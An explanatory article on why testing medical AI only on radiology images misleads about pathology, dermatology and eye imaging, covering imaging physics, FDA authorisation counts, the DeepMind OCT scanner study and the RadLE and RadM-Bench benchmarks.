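# Radiology-only evaluation of medical AI and its limits for pathology, dermatology and other medical images

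## What radiology-only evaluation means and how medical images differ

Medical image AI is software that takes a picture made for medical purposes and returns something a clinician can use, such as a diagnosis, an outline of an organ or an answer to a written question. Much of the field developed in radiology, the specialty that looks inside the body with X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and radioactive tracers. Radiology departments store their images digitally, several hospitals have released large collections for research, and most of the AI devices that the US regulator has authorised are for radiology. Other specialists use different images: pathologists diagnose cancer from stained tissue, dermatologists look at skin, and eye doctors work from photographs and scans of the retina. Each way of making a medical image is an imaging modality,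 and a division within a modality is a submodality. For example, phase-contrast microscopy is a submodality of microscopy. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, whose 410 biomedical datasets cover 11 modalities and 35 submodalities.

A radiology-only evaluation tests medical AI using only radiology images, whatever claims people make from the results. Such a test can be good. The problem is that people often treat a model's strong or weak performance on radiology images as a fact about medical AI in general.

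*MedVH* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this happens. It tested seven vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, for hallucination, meaning confident statements that the evidence does not support. The abstract refers to hallucination "within the medical context" and warns that medically adapted models (general models with further training on medical data) are often more prone to it than general ones. The body of the paper, however, explains that the work focuses on chest X-rays. Pathology images appear as decoys. The model gets a question about one image together with an unrelated picture and should notice the mismatch. Spotting a decoy takes very little medical knowledge, as Gu and colleagues note, and does not show whether a model can read a tissue slide.

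Two other medical hallucination tests cover CT and MRI as well as X-rays, according to *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), but these are all radiology images. Other papers match their claims more closely to what they tested. *HalluCXR* (2026) specifies chest radiographs in its title. The paper on Google's MedGemma, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, makes a broad claim and reports separate results for chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin and retina. Caution is also needed when generalizing between types of 3D scan. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of methods for showing which parts of a scan drove a model's output, found that 17 of its 32 studies used MRI, and it advises against applying the conclusions to CT or eye scans without qualification.

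### Two kinds of generalisation

A model that reads chest X-rays from one hospital may later be used on chest X-rays from another hospital, from a different manufacturer's machine, or of older and sicker patients. This requires generalisation within a modality, because the physics of the image stays the same and only the details change. Generalisation across modalities requires a model to handle images that come from a different physical process, show different things, and call for different medical knowledge.

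The meaning of a cross-modality claim depends on the system. Nobody expects a program that outlines the liver on CT to diagnose a rash, so for specialised software the claim is usually about the method, roughly that deep learning "works in medicine". For a vision-language model, which accepts any picture, the claim is about the model itself, and a user can act on it by uploading a skin photograph instead of an X-ray.

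*T-Gated Adapter* (Khadka, 2026) tested one model on new CT collections and on a new modality. The model was trained on 30 abdominal CT scans to outline 13 organs and scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The mean score was 0.704 on unseen scans from the same collection, 0.544 and 0.513 on CT scans from two other collections, and 0.366 on MRI scans, which were absent from the training. A conventional network with the same CT training scored only 0.224 on MRI. Each test had only ten scans, so small differences are unreliable, but a new CT collection lowered the score by about a quarter and a new modality by about half. CT and MRI are also relatively similar, since both show the same organs in grey cross-sections, whereas organ outlining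 has no counterpart on a skin photograph.

How much a model loses within a modality also varies from one modality to the next. *LocAnyMed* (2026) presents a model that draws a box around whatever a text prompt names, and compares its scores on familiar datasets with its scores on datasets from other sources. The model kept 74.8% of its score on optical images, 38.3% on ultrasound, 20.1% on X-ray and 11.3% on CT. A team that had tested on CT alone would have concluded that new data sources ruin this model, and for optical images that would have been wrong. So radiology-only evaluation can mislead in the pessimistic direction as well. (The percentages may partly reflect the particular datasets, since two CT collections can differ in what their makers chose to label as well as in how the scans look.)

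Performance can also drop between one set of radiology questions and another. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, trained simple linear classifiers to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions from a vision-language model's internal activations, then tested each classifier on other question sets. With the small model InternVL3-1B, a classifier trained on pathology questions scored 82.2% on pathology but 57.4% on each of two radiology sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. A classifier trained on VQA-RAD scored 75.2% on SLAKE, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute to the shared radiology content. But a classifier trained on SLAKE scored only 58.9% on VQA-RAD, hardly better than the pathology classifier. With another model, LLaVA, transfer between the two radiology sets gave 54.7% and 50.6%. Question format may matter too. The pathology items were all yes/no, while SLAKE also has items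 with four options, and a classifier trained only on yes/no items cannot learn to pick the third or fourth. These figures are weak evidence for a sharp divide between radiology and pathology, but they do show that radiology is not uniform.

### How the main image types are made

Knowing how the images are made makes it easier to judge how much modalities differ. In the table, the reference standard is the source of the correct answers that researchers score a model against. The first five rows belong to radiology, though many countries treat nuclear imaging as its own specialty. Sizes are typical values, and individual machines vary.

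| Modality | How the image forms | Typical size and dimensions | Fixed physical meaning of colour or intensity | Who takes it, under what control | Usual reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | X-rays cross the body and cast a shadow on a detector | One or two flat grey images, 2,000–3,000 pixels a side | None; brightness depends on exposure and processing | Radiographer, standard positions; bedside images vary more | Radiologists' reading, sometimes a later CT |
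| CT | An X-ray source circles the patient and a computer reconstructs cross-sections | Tens to over 1,000 slices of 512 × 512 pixels | Yes: Hounsfield units, with water at 0 and air at −1,000 | Radiographer, set protocol | Radiologist panel, biopsy, surgery or follow-up |
| MRI | Hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field emit radio signals | Several stacks of 20–200 slices, 256–512 pixels a side | Usually none; the scale changes with scanner and settings | Radiographer; protocols differ between hospitals | Radiologist panel, biopsy, surgery or follow-up |
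| Ultrasound | A probe sends sound into the body and records the echoes | Video or still frames, several hundred pixels a side | None; depends on gain, depth and angle | Sonographer or doctor, by hand; very operator-dependent | Expert reading, another scan or biopsy |
| Nuclear imaging (PET, SPECT) | Detectors record radiation from an injected tracer | Coarse 3D volume, about 64–400 pixels a side | Partly; calibrated PET measures tracer uptake, which varies with dose and timing | Technologist, set dose and waiting time | Biopsy, follow-up or expert reading |
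| Whole-slide pathology | Light passes through a thin, stained slice of tissue | Flat colour image, often billions of pixels | None; colour depends on stain, laboratory and scanner | Laboratory staff prepare the slide; the scanner is automatic | Pathologists' diagnosis or annotations |
| Clinical skin photographs | An ordinary camera records light from the skin | Flat colour image, a few million pixels | None; depends on lighting and camera | Patient or clinician; little control | Biopsy for suspected cancer, otherwise dermatologists' opinion |
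| Dermoscopy | A magnifying, specially lit lens at the skin shows structures under the surface | Flat colour image, up to several million pixels | None, though the built-in light narrows the variation | Trained clinician with a handheld device | Biopsy of removed lesions; follow-up or expert opinion for others |
| Retinal photographs | A camera lights the retina through the pupil | Flat colour image, 1,000–4,000 pixels a side | None; depends on flash, camera and eye pigment | Technician or nurse; the patient's head on a rest | Trained graders with a severity scale |
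| Optical coherence tomography (OCT) | Near-infrared light reflects off the layers of the retina | 3D, for example 128 slices over 6 × 6 mm | None; texture and brightness differ between makers | Technician or optometrist; the patient's head on a rest | Specialists' reading, or the final diagnosis in the records |
| Endoscopy | A camera with its own light travels through a body passage | Colour video, 1,000–2,000 pixels wide | None; depends on distance, light and fluid | Doctor steers by hand; technique shapes the view | Biopsy or expert reading |

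CT stands out in the table's fourth column because Hounsfield units follow a common scale. This let Khadka clip every CT scan to the same window, from −125 to 275 units. The MRI scans had no such scale, so Khadka had to rescale each one using its own 1st and 99th percentiles of brightness. A method that works because a given number means the same tissue density in every hospital loses that advantage on nearly every other row of the table.

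Image size matters as much. A chest X-ray can be shrunk considerably before it enters a model and still be usable. An ordinary tissue slide scanned at 20× magnification produces a file of 1–2 gigabytes (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*), so software has to cut the image into tiles.

Medical images also differ in how the correct diagnosis is established. A biopsy gives about the firmest evidence medicine has on whether a mole is a melanoma, but for most rashes there is only opinion. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses photographs that patients submitted themselves, each reviewed by up to three dermatologists, so a model's score there measures agreement with those dermatologists. A score of 90% against a panel's opinion is therefore not equivalent to 90% against biopsy results.

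A single medical specialty can use several kinds of images. *LMOD+* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 32,633 eye images of five kinds: colour retinal photographs (43.2%), scanning laser images of the retina (30.6%), OCT (11.8%), photographs of the lens (7.5%) and scenes from surgery (6.9%). A claim about "AI for eyes" can therefore be too broad if it rests on tests with only one of these kinds, just as a claim about medical AI can be too broad if it rests on radiology alone.

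### Terms for reading a test result

Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the percentage of people without it who test negative. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic damage in retinal photographs, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people at ten primary-care sites.

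Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. The Croatian roadmap cites an AUC of 0.936 for a system tested on nearly 72,000 retinal images, so the patient with the disease would score higher in about 94 of 100 such pairs.

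Prevalence is the share of people in a group who have the disease. It decides what a positive result is worth, through the formula

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Given IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity, 70% of its positive results would be correct in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only 16% would be correct in a population where 2% have it.

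Case mix is the blend of diseases, severities and healthy people in a test set. Unlike prevalence, it can change sensitivity and specificity. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, criticized earlier studies for reporting high accuracy for one eye disease, age-related macular degeneration, on datasets that left out patients with other diseases. Leaving them out makes the task easier, because a disease is harder to distinguish from similar diseases than from health.

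A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data, and it is wider when the test is smaller. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that their classifier beat ordinary prompting by 5.1 percentage points for one model on 263 radiology questions, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.0. The interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no gain.

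Domain shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. For example, a laboratory's slides may all turn slightly bluer after it changes its staining supplier. D'Cunha and colleagues use the term "batch effects" for such shifts, which come from scanners, protocols or institutions.

External validation means testing on data from institutions that supplied none of the development data. The glossary in Eye News also defines local validation, a narrower check on data from the site that plans to use the system. Researchers do both less often than one might hope. Of 13 studies in *Performance of OCT-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Detecting and Predicting Glaucoma Progression*, one included an external test, and the other twelve used splits of their own data. External validation also tests only whether a system generalises to new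 institutions, not whether it generalises to other types of medical image. A chest X-ray system that performs well at twenty outside hospitals has still been evaluated only on radiology images.

### The 2018 eye-scan study

A well-known demonstration of domain shift in medical imaging comes from outside radiology. Google's DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital developed a system that reads OCT scans of the eye and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral to a specialist, or observation only. De Fauw and colleagues built it in two stages. The first is a segmentation network that turns the raw scan into a map of 15 classes of tissue, disease and image artefact. It was trained on 877 scans, with about three of the 128 slices in each outlined by hand. The second stage uses only this map to produce diagnoses and a referral recommendation, and was trained on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients.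 The design was meant to separate variation between scanners, handled in the first stage, from variation between patients, handled in the second.

The team used the final diagnosis in patient records, which was not known at the first visit, as the reference standard. On 997 new patients the system got 55 referrals wrong, an error rate of 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. Roughly a quarter of the patients were in each referral category.

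All of those scans came from one type of machine, made by Topcon. De Fauw and colleagues then ran the unchanged system on scans of 116 patients taken with a second type, Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis, and the error rate rose to 46.6%, even though the modality and the hospital were the same. The errors came from the first stage, which misclassified the unfamiliar texture as additional layers of retina. The system ran five copies of the segmentation network side by side, and on these scans the five maps disagreed strongly, which is a useful warning sign if someone monitors it.

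The team adapted the system to the new machine by outlining tissue in 152 of the machine's scans, retraining the first stage on old and new scans together, and leaving the second stage unchanged. Errors fell to 4 out of 116, or 3.4%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the result does not show that the system worked better on the second machine than on the first. In a smaller trial on 61 scans from a third manufacturer, Zeiss, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 9.8% after retraining with six scans. The two-stage design was no more accurate on the original machine, where a single network trained from scan to referral also had a 5.5% error rate. Its advantage was that adapting it to a new machine required only a small number of newly labelled scans.

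DeepMind wrote in its announcement that the technology "can be easily applied to different types of eye scanners", and that a product would need clinical trials and regulatory approval. The following year, Moorfields Eye Hospital transferred its agreements to Google Health, according to the hospital's *DeepMind Updates*.

A test of the Moorfields-DeepMind system in ordinary use did not appear until December 2025. *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on HERMES, a British trial in high-street optometry practices that also examined the system, now called Octane. The system could process scans from 204 of the 396 participants. It supported two of the scanner makers found in the practices, and 30% of the images from those two makers had an unsuitable size or format. The accuracy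 figures exclude the 192 participants whose scans it could not process.

For the 204, sensitivity for the need for a referral was 96.4% and specificity was 20.0% (confidence interval 8.4% to 36.9%). The interval is wide because only about 35 people, by the reported figures, needed no referral. Optometrists had enrolled only patients they already suspected of having disease, so the case mix was very different from that of 2018. Among patients who did need a referral, the system chose the wrong urgency in 14.8% of cases and human assessors in 2.8%. The comparison was not quite even, because the humans also had the clinical history and the patient's preferences, while the system had only the scan. Sharma and colleagues judged the system less accurate than hospital experts and about as accurate as community optometrists on urgent referrals.

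They also rescored the system, after the fact, against its own preset referral rules. Every referral it made then counted as correct, but only 69.2% of its decisions not to refer did. The high prevalence of disease in the group lowers that percentage.

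## US device authorisations: how much is radiology, and what a clearance claims

A company that wants to sell diagnostic imaging software in the United States usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, and about three-quarters of the entries are for radiology.

The FDA updated its list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026, according to its device news log, *CDRH New* (2026). The consultancy IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in that version for its *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA had authorised 181 of them in the first half of 2026, including 135 for radiology. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,230 radiology devices in all, followed by 154 in cardiovascular medicine. These counts are approximate because the FDA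 finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

### Radiology's share over thirty years

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,430 devices on the list with decisions up to the end of 2025. They grouped the devices by panel, the FDA advisory committee to which the agency assigns each device. There is roughly one panel per medical specialty.

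| Period | All devices | Radiology | Cardiovascular | Neurology | Eye | Pathology | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 (35.7%) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.181 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 (62.1%) | 36 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.427 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 347 (85.5%) | 34 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.738 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 614 (77.5%) | 62 | 45 | 4 | 6 | 0.612 |
| Total | 1,430 | 1,094 (76.5%) | 136 | 65 | 10 | 9 | – |

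The last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, calculated here as the sum of the squared shares of all the specialties. It would equal 1 if one specialty held every device and about 0.06 if all 17 specialties held equal numbers. The index mostly tracks radiology, whose share in 2020–2022 contributes 0.855², or 0.731, of the total of 0.738. The fall to 0.612 therefore almost entirely reflects the fall in radiology's share.

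Radiology authorisations still rose in absolute terms, from 347 to 614 between the last two periods, while those of all other specialties together tripled, from 59 to 178. Neurology and cardiovascular medicine accounted for more than half of the increase outside radiology, but some of their software reads signals such as electrocardiograms (electrical traces of the heartbeat) rather than images. The eye panel stayed at four devices. Pathology rose from one to six, too few to establish a trend. Gastroenterology and urology rose from 4 to 19, which Lee and Youn link to the growth of labelled colonoscopy video. The recent growth outside radiology has therefore brought only a little more regulatory experience with pathology slides and almost none with eye images.

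Dermatology does not appear in the table because the FDA has no dermatology panel. It reviews skin devices mainly under general and plastic surgery, so a count by panel cannot show how many there are.

Lee and Youn stress that a panel is a regulatory label and does not always match where clinicians use a device. Emergency doctors or neurologists may act on the output of a triage tool that the FDA files under radiology. The label does not identify the imaging modality either. From names and product codes, Lee and Youn could work out the modality for only 629 of the 1,094 radiology devices: 200 for CT, 124 for ultrasound, 109 for MRI, 51 for X-ray or fluoroscopy (live X-ray video), 44 for mammography and the rest for dental imaging, radiotherapy planning and nuclear medicine. Most of the remaining 465 were general software for processing or managing images. The list counts authorisations, so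 a new version of an old product can appear as a second device.

### Why radiology came first

Radiology went digital early. Manufacturers and radiologists agreed on a common file standard, DICOM, in the 1980s and 1990s, and hospitals then accumulated scans that software could read. Pathologists can diagnose a biopsy at a microscope without a digital image, so a laboratory has to buy scanners and change its routine before it has images to train AI on.

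Training also needs labels. Radiologists write a report on almost every scan, and researchers can use software to extract the findings from stored reports. Several large public chest X-ray collections were labelled this way. The method takes little work but is imperfect, since radiologists may hedge or leave out findings they think are unimportant. Pathologists write reports too, but these became useful as labels only once the matching slides had been digitised.

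Many radiology tasks are also easy to define, such as finding a bleed, measuring a nodule or moving an urgent scan up the queue. And scanner makers can sell AI as an add-on to machines hospitals already own. IntuitionLabs credits GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Canon with 304 radiology authorisations between them, more than a quarter of the total. Among the large, long-established companies in Lee and Youn's data, 93% of authorisations were in radiology, against 72% for start-ups. Scanner makers are only part of the explanation, though, because start-ups account for 666 of the 1,094 radiology devices.

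The data show who obtained authorisations but not why, and Lee and Youn present their explanations as plausible rather than proven. None of them implies that AI reads radiology images better than other medical images. Radiology's lead may reflect storage, labels and business models as much as the difficulty of the task.

The authorisation process probably helps to preserve radiology's lead. Of the 1,430 devices, 1,376 came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). The new product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A developer who finds no such predicate will probably need the De Novo route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, as Lenz (2025) explains in *FDA's Latest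 Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. That route accounts for 37 devices, and full premarket approval, for the riskiest products, accounts for 17. A company with a new chest CT tool has many more predicates to choose from than one with a new slide-reading tool.

### The intended-use statement

Each authorisation covers a stated intended use, which sets out the purpose, patients and inputs for which the company may market the device. The FDA judges whether the company's studies suit that use. If the FDA clears software for finding bleeds on head CT, the company has therefore made no claim about brain MRI, and the FDA has not examined one.

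The categories are narrow. One covers radiology software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious of cancer, and another covers software that triages scans and notifies a doctor, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt several such categories from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The agency refused in April 2026, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency added that earlier clearances of similar devices did not remove the need for review. By that reasoning, successful radiology products can hardly establish that a skin or pathology product works. In September the FDA's log listed a further official notice on exempting radiology software of this kind.

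The FDA authorises a device for a specific use, as two examples show. In February 2018 it authorised ContaCT, from Viz.ai, which looks for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. In September 2021 it authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI software it allowed for helping pathologists read digital slides of prostate biopsies. Both took the De Novo route, and the FDA has published an account of the evidence for each.

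| | ContaCT (radiology) | Paige Prostate (pathology) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | CT angiogram of the brain, a CT scan with injected dye that shows the blood vessels | Whole-slide image of a stained prostate needle biopsy, from a specified Philips scanner |
| Patients | People scanned for a possible acute stroke | People who have had a prostate biopsy |
| Permitted output | An alert to a specialist, alongside the normal reading of the scan | The one spot on the slide most suspicious for cancer, shown after the pathologist's own first review |
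| Main test data | 300 existing scans | 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without |
| What the test measured | The software's own accuracy | The accuracy of 16 pathologists with and without the software |
| Reference standard | Neuroradiologists' readings | Pathologists' diagnosis of the tissue |

ContaCT's sensitivity and specificity were both a little under 90%, and the company submitted further evidence that its alerts notified specialists sooner than the usual process did. With Paige Prostate, pathologists' detection of cancer on single slides rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, or about 12 more of the 171 cancer slides each. The software had no effect on their reading of benign slides. The FDA noted that the study did not measure the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which usually rests on several biopsy samples.

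These results cannot be ranked against each other. The ContaCT figures measure software working alone, while the Paige figure measures how much pathologists improved with help. A strong program could produce a small gain if the pathologists were already very good. The reference standards also differ in strength, since the correct answers came from tissue for Paige Prostate and from readings of a scan for ContaCT. Neither device was tested on the other's kind of image, and neither may take it as input.

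Paige Prostate's authorisation is narrow within pathology too. It covers one organ, one way of taking the sample and one scanner, so it excludes breast biopsies and prostate slides from a scanner the company has not had reviewed. A hospital can't use the total number of authorised devices to judge whether AI can help its pathologists, because the answer depends on the tissue and the scanner.

### What the FDA asks of test data

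In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft of its main advice on evidence for AI devices. The draft covers products from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that companies keep test data separate from development data and use test cases that represent the patients and conditions named in the intended use. It also recommends that they explain how they established the correct answers, and report results with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups of patients. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm HLC, highlights representative populations, bias and monitoring for performance drift after release.

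In the draft, representativeness depends on the intended use. A company seeking authorisation only for chest X-rays can therefore use chest X-rays alone, provided the patients and machines are varied enough. This rule is sensible for one product, but it means the regulator could receive a thousand well-run submissions for radiology products and still have no test on a skin photograph.

The FDA has not finalised the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority of two lists, and the agency did not publish it that year. In October 2026 the FDA moved it to the higher-priority list for the following twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even final guidance makes recommendations that do not bind companies the way a regulation does.

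Vision-language models fit this system poorly, because an authorisation fixes the inputs in advance. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces free text or images. It proposes testing them first on benchmarks and then through what the FDA (2026) calls clinical confirmation. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) includes intended-use boundaries among the questions these devices raise. The FDA paper would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither measure counts how many kinds of image the device accepts, so a device could score as low-risk on both and still be used on images it was never tested on.

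### Authorisation and patient outcomes

An authorisation is also weak evidence that patients do better. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them over time. Twelve had posted results, and three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

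The count of three devices out of 1,357 may be too low, because a search that links trials to products can miss a study that uses a different product name or is listed in another country's registry. Many of the devices are also tools for sharpening or organising images, and a trial with deaths as the endpoint would make little sense for them. But these reasons don't easily explain the low count for software that detects disease or sets the order in which doctors see patients. Most authorised detection tools have been shown, at best, to find what experts find, and most of those tools are for radiology.

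## Radiology's Last Exam: what a radiology benchmark shows and where it stops

Doctors and patients already show medical scans to general chatbots. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared five general-purpose vision-language models with four board-certified radiologists and four radiology trainees on 50 difficult cases.

### How the benchmark works

Radiologists and trainees from several institutions sent in cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them. They chose complex cases that both had come across in the past five years and that a reader could give a single clear diagnosis from the image alone. They left out cases that needed laboratory results or a second kind of scan. The set has 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Datta and colleagues keep it private so that developers cannot train models on it.

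Each reader saw one image per case and had to name the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The team prompted the models to give only the diagnosis, without explanation or expressions of doubt. In August 2025 the team ran every model three times through its public web interface, with the reasoning mode on, and averaged the scores.

| Reader | All 50 cases (95% interval) | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
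|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% (75–90) | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% (39–52) | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% (20–42) | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% (19–39) | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% (14–33) | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% (6–19) | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% (0–3) | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The overall human scores don't match the scores by modality. Weighted by number of cases, the trainees' scores on the three modalities average 56%, but their reported overall score is 45%. The radiologists' scores average 87%, but their reported overall score is 83%. The models' overall scores do match. Some of the published human figures are therefore probably wrong, and the trainees' true score is uncertain by about ten points.

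Longer reasoning barely raised GPT-5's score. Datta and colleagues ran the model through its API at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it scored 25%, 25% and 26%. Each case took about 66 seconds at high effort and about 10 at low effort.

Radiology's Last Exam also uses the reasoning text to sort the mistakes into three groups. Perceptual errors are mistakes about what is visible. GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube that carries urine from the kidney, at the point where it enters the bladder. It also reported cysts in both kidneys, though the kidneys were normal. Interpretive errors draw the wrong conclusion from a correct observation. GPT-5 noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, when the injury was to the joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade. In communication errors, the conclusion contradicts the description. GPT-5 listed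 signs of overinflated lungs and then called the chest X-ray normal. It also tended to diagnose common acute conditions, such as pneumonia, on chest images that showed rare malformations.

Datta and colleagues give examples of these errors but no counts. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. Similar categories would suit mistakes on tissue slides or skin photographs, but the examples don't show how often each kind would occur there.

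### Scores since September 2025

In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested Google's new model on the same 50 cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It scored 51% in a single run through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API, compared with 30% for GPT-5. They call it the first general model to outperform the trainees, which is true if the trainees scored 45%. If the correct figure is nearer 56%, as the modality scores imply, Gemini 3.0 Pro only about matched them.

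In 2026 the same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, released RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the laboratory tested 16 models and changed the scoring. A model now rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know." A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

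These rules can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. A model that answered every case at full confidence and got 60% right would score 400 of the 2,000 available points, while one that was right on half the cases and declined the other half would score 1,000. The human experts scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, nearly matching the experts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and medically adapted models answered almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The laboratory plans to keep adding models, so these scores will become outdated.

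Near-expert accuracy in naming a diagnosis does not extend to every radiology task. *ABRA* (2026) tests models as agents inside a radiology viewer, the software radiologists use to look at scans. When given the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 for marking them on the scan and 1.00 for assigning a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image is. When it had to find the abnormalities itself, it scored 0.02 and 0.64 on the same tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the ten models at marking its own findings, with a score of 0.25. The models could operate the software well enough, so most of the drop came from reading the images.

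### What RadLE's limits rule out

Datta and colleagues state that they deliberately chose difficult cases to test the models' limits rather than to represent ordinary work. GPT-5's 30% therefore doesn't show its accuracy on everyday scans, and the trainees' score doesn't mean that they misread half of what they see on a normal day. Every case also had a specific diagnosis to find, so RadLE can't measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy person and supports no claim about screening.

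RadLE's use of single images also limits what its scores can show. A radiologist reading a CT scan may scroll through hundreds of slices, and finding the one that matters is much of the job. In RadLE, someone had already chosen the slice. A high score would therefore not show that a model can read a whole scan, and a model that scored poorly might have done better with the neighbouring slices.

The readers had no clinical history either. In practice, a radiologist usually knows the patient's age and symptoms and can often look at earlier scans. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how accurate a model would be with that information, or how much the gap between models and radiologists would change if both had it.

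Datta and colleagues also describe the work as a pilot, with 50 cases and four people in each human group. They call the results by modality exploratory, and the intervals are wide. GPT-5's 45% on MRI comes from 13 cases, and its interval of 25% to 67% overlaps those for CT and X-ray, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 reads MRI best. The web interfaces could change without notice, so the scores apply only to the versions available on the test days in August 2025.

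### Whole scans, hospital cases and two languages

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RadM-Bench, a larger benchmark that fills several of these gaps. Its 720 cases include clinical histories and are divided equally among nine branches of radiology. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection, and half are previously unpublished routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases make up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the hospital cases.

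Radiology's Last Exam tested ten models, all now fairly old. Each model ranked five possible diagnoses. Two radiologists who did not know which model had written the answers gave each diagnosis 1 point for the right class of disease, 2 if it also had either the location or the cause, and 3 if it had both. They multiplied the points by a weight that fell from 1.0 for the first diagnosis to 0.2 for the fifth, and the highest product became the score. A complete diagnosis in second place earned 3 × 0.8, or 2.4.

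For the hospital cases, the models received either a few key images picked by a radiologist or the whole scan as video. The table gives mean scores out of 3 for the six larger models, which received the clinical history in every condition. The video in the last column contained one frame in five.

| Model | Teaching cases, key images | Hospital cases, key images | Hospital cases, whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|
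| OpenAI o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

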